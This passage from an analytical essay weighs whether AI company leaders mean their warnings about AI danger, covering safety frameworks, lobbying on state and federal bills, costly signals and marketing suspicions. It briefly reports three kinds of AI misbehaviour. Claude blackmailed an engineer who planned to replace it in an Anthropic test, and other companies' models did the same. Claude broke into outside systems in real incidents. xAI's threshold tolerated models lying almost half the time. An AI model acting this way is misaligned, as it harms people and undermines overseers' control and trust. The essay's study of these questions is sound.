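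Anthropic once had such a condition, a promise to pause, but dropped it in February 2026. The MisAnthropic Statement is right that this was a weakening but wrong to call it quiet. Anthropic published the new policy, its chief science officer discussed it with a magazine, and Karnofsky defended it at length. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected in October that Anthropic had been the first company to write a second, weaker safety framework, with nothing binding about how it uses models internally. That would be a serious gap, because internal use is where AI helps to build its successors. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, but a stopping condition is useful largely because it is inflexible.

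In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more generous promise than any Anthropic has made. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. But OpenAI judges for itself whose values are compatible, and it has gone on competing with Anthropic. Its April 2025 safety framework also let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided it first confirmed that the risk had changed and announced what it was doing.

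xAI's framework of August 2025 included a condition that outsiders could test. To limit the danger of losing control of a model, xAI would release it only if it lied less than half the time in MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. A company that allows nearly one lie in two has set a clear standard and a very low one.

### Candour about the danger

Nate Soares published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* the day after the MisAnthropic Statement, which he had signed. One of his complaints concerns a television interview in September 2026. By his account, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and Amodei replied that Coxon, who had just resigned, was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon disowned that claim almost immediately. Soares thinks Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going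 wrong was "not all that high".

A year earlier, Amodei had said at an Axios event that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is high by any ordinary standard. He may have become more optimistic since then, or meant something different by "wrong". But people deciding how much to fear his company's products could reasonably expect him to explain the difference.

Anthropic also wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. It attributed them to a misconfiguration and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the letter back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepted Calvin's criticism that the letter could have been handled better. Anthropic asks the public to rely on its private evidence, and more letters like this one would give people less reason to do so.

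Anthropic's language about stopping has been confusing too. In June 2026 it asked for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In November its chief executive, Amodei, called a pause undesirable. The two statements are compatible, since a company can want the option to pause without wanting to use it. But a reader who saw only the first would probably think Anthropic was more open to a halt than Amodei is.

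Altman once avoided much the same question as Amodei. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a senator quoted this at a 2023 hearing and suggested that he might have meant jobs, Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

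Musk has been blunter, putting the chance of disaster at 10% to 20%, but his company, xAI, has been less forthcoming. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish with a new model, and supplied one the following month. Anthropic has not been fully open either. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with the company.

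### Whether the lobbying matches the speeches

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his sincerity makes little difference. He argues that Amodei's pacing proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would have the government require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way, and would prefer that regulators aggressively use the powers they already have.

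Critics can call a builder a hypocrite if it doesn't follow its own proposal, and call the proposal self-serving if it does. The fairest evidence of good faith is therefore in the parts of a proposal that would require more of the builder than it already does. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is one, since Anthropic waits only 14. Another is his call for a government power to block training, which would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone.

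A draft bill that leaked in October 2026 showed what Anthropic had been asking for in private. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Cimino's defence point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

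The bill would have overridden parts of state law. Cimino said Anthropic had been willing since 2024 to accept this only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that it would rewrite the text to give states a larger role. Mowshowitz replied that the standard on offer was not very strong. He has also written that the bill was not clearly better than no bill.

To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, with support from an independent evaluator's assessment. Cimino said that such a power needed safeguards against abuse, and compared it to the emergency powers in workplace safety laws. Mowshowitz pointed out that workplace inspectors can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He thought AI needed something even faster, because officials can't undo a loss of control. He also noted that the company would probably choose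 the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside.

The bill's duties began at a level of risk taken from California law. Cimino granted that it was probably time to reconsider that level. He said the bill left out pacing because Amodei's September ideas were too new to turn into legislation. That is plausible, since the text was already circulating that month. Amodei's five November principles are considerably stronger than the leaked draft, though they are not yet a bill. Readers can judge whether Anthropic means them by comparing them with the next text it sends to Congress.

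Anthropic's earlier record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to soften SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, including by removing the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After the legislators made many of the changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but he did not fully endorse it, and the governor vetoed it. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's weaker successor to SB 1047. He told Calvin that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

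The gap at OpenAI has been wider. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI. A month later, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies released models would be disastrous. Greg Brockman, who now wants limits on superintelligence, became a major funder of Leading the Future, a political group formed that year to fight candidates who favour strict state rules. While California was debating SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin for his private messages about the bill. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was behind its critics.

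Altman and Brockman may have changed their minds since then, and the attack on Hugging Face gave them good reason to. If Brockman has, he could show it by paying for campaigns in favour of the limits he now proposes.

Musk's support for SB 1047 in 2024 counts in his favour, because his own company would have had to obey it and most of the industry opposed it. xAI later sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, but that law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the lawsuit is poor evidence of hypocrisy about the danger he warns of.

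### What the builder gives up

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere party would not accept the loss it involves. Suppose outsiders think a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere companies would warn about AI, and 60% of insincere ones would too because warnings attract attention, then a warning should raise the outsiders' estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to only 60%. If 50% of sincere companies would delay a valuable model, but only 10% of insincere ones would, a delay should raise that estimate to 83%.

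In October 2026, Calvin in effect criticized Anthropic for sending the wrong signals. Besides the weaker safety policies and the draft bill, his nine-item list included a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and that Anthropic had begun them before he called for pacing. Both points are true, but anyone who thinks the pace is dangerous will see ordinary business as the problem. The computing deals also give Anthropic a reason to resist any slowdown that would leave the computers idle.

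Amodei replied by listing what Anthropic had given up. Besides the delay to Mythos and the filters against biological weapons, he named the company's clash with the US Department of War, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and its support for restrictions on chip exports to China. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting those restrictions. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. He still welcomed the scrutiny, saying that strong resistance to corporate power is healthy in a free society.

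These choices are evidence of different things. Filters against biological weapons lose Anthropic some customers, and a company that cared only about sales would probably make them looser. Export controls also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so a selfish company might support them too. Refusing the Pentagon's terms was expensive, and it showed that Amodei would lose money to keep Claude out of certain military uses, but not that he would lose money to slow AI development.

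The closest Anthropic has come to compensation is its recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the price investors first paid. Wisor would want to know whether the money goes to the people the company puts at risk. Nobody can compensate them for the worst outcome. Anthropic could also accept legal responsibility for the damage its models do, even if nobody can prove it was careless. That would go further than the draft bill, which Cimino said left companies' existing liability in place.

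Karpf puts more weight on a sacrifice that Anthropic did not make. He wrote in September that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Selling shares adds investors who expect growth, and they will make any later slowdown harder. But the sale also raised money that Anthropic would need to stay at the frontier, so a sincere believer in its strategy would have sold shares too. The decision is better evidence of how much Amodei trusts the strategy than of whether he believes his warnings.

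### The suspicion that the warnings are marketing

Critics who call Anthropic a hypocrite assume that it believes its warnings and ignores them, while others suspect that it doesn't believe them. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing charge of "doom marketing", or advertising products as so good that they are dangerous. It also notes that Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown days after filing confidentially to sell shares. Thompson sympathises with the cynics. Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release to the public, and two months later released Fable, a version of the same model with guardrails.

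A sincere company that needed two months to build the guardrails would have followed the same sequence. If the warnings were only advertising, they were risky, since the US government restricted Fable within days of its release.

Some of the warnings are meant to persuade. In one exercise, Anthropic's researchers put Claude in an invented company where it learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it often resorted to blackmail. One of Anthropic's alignment researchers said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers (quoted in Willison 2026). Policymakers should bear in mind that the researchers chose the scenario for its effect, but the behavior they observed was real. Models from several other companies also resorted to blackmail when Anthropic's researchers tested them.

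Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a different objection, that Anthropic has concentrated on possible catastrophes and given too little attention to harm its products already do, such as when people use them for fraud. She called the pledge it dropped a "veneer of safety". A company can sincerely fear a distant disaster and still find it convenient that talk of it draws attention away from current complaints. This is a good reason to judge Anthropic on both present harms and catastrophic risks, but it isn't evidence that the disaster won't happen.

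The history of the warnings is evidence against the theory that they are only marketing. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity before OpenAI existed. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before he and his colleagues founded Anthropic. Hinton left Google to give similar warnings. Coxon, who was leaving his job in the industry, said that his fears were not a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune (2026). A warning can be both sincere and good for business, and at Anthropic it probably is. The State of AI points out that the company's willingness to name the danger is part of its brand and initially attracted Coxon.

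A related suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economist Bruce Yandle described the general pattern in 1983. American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had the support of Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and of bootleggers, who had the market to themselves that day. DuPont's self-interest helped produce a good treaty on the ozone layer, so it is more useful to ask whom a proposed AI law would burden than what motivates its supporters.

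SB 53 is hard to explain as regulatory capture, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares most newcomers. A pacing law could protect the leading company or help its rivals catch up, depending on its design. Suppose the leader scores 170 on a capability measure and its nearest rival scores 160. If the law lets each improve by 10 points a year, the leader stays ahead indefinitely. If it sets a ceiling of 175 for everyone, the rival soon catches up. Amodei has proposed limits on the rate of progress, and Altman and Brockman prefer thresholds. Legislators should notice which version each company asks for and how far ahead it is at the time.

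Governments don't need to settle anyone's motives before they act. The British politician Darren Jones wrote to world leaders that the debate ranged from fears about the end of humanity to claims of marketing hype before companies sell shares. "Either way, governments must now step in," he added, as City AM reported. He is right up to a point, whether the companies are lying or honest. If the danger were entirely invented, governments might need to act against misleading advertising, but they wouldn't need the treaty on superintelligence that Jones wants.

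Warnings about AI have recently become legally riskier for the companies that give them. A company selling shares has to describe its main risks to investors, who can sue if the description misleads them. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* suggested a mock first item for Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of risks, which said there was no guarantee the product would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

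The warnings show that the leaders knew of a danger, which will make it awkward for the companies to call it far-fetched in court. But most of those leaders have asked for a slower pace, so quoting them does little to help the plaintiffs show that a halt is the right remedy.

The suit also makes public warnings more convincing, because an executive who only wanted publicity would now hesitate to give one. But an executive who sincerely wants to warn people faces the same legal risk. If frank companies lose in court and silent ones don't, the public will hear less about the danger as it grows. A law requiring every frontier developer to publish its own estimate of the risk would remove the penalty for being the only one to do so.
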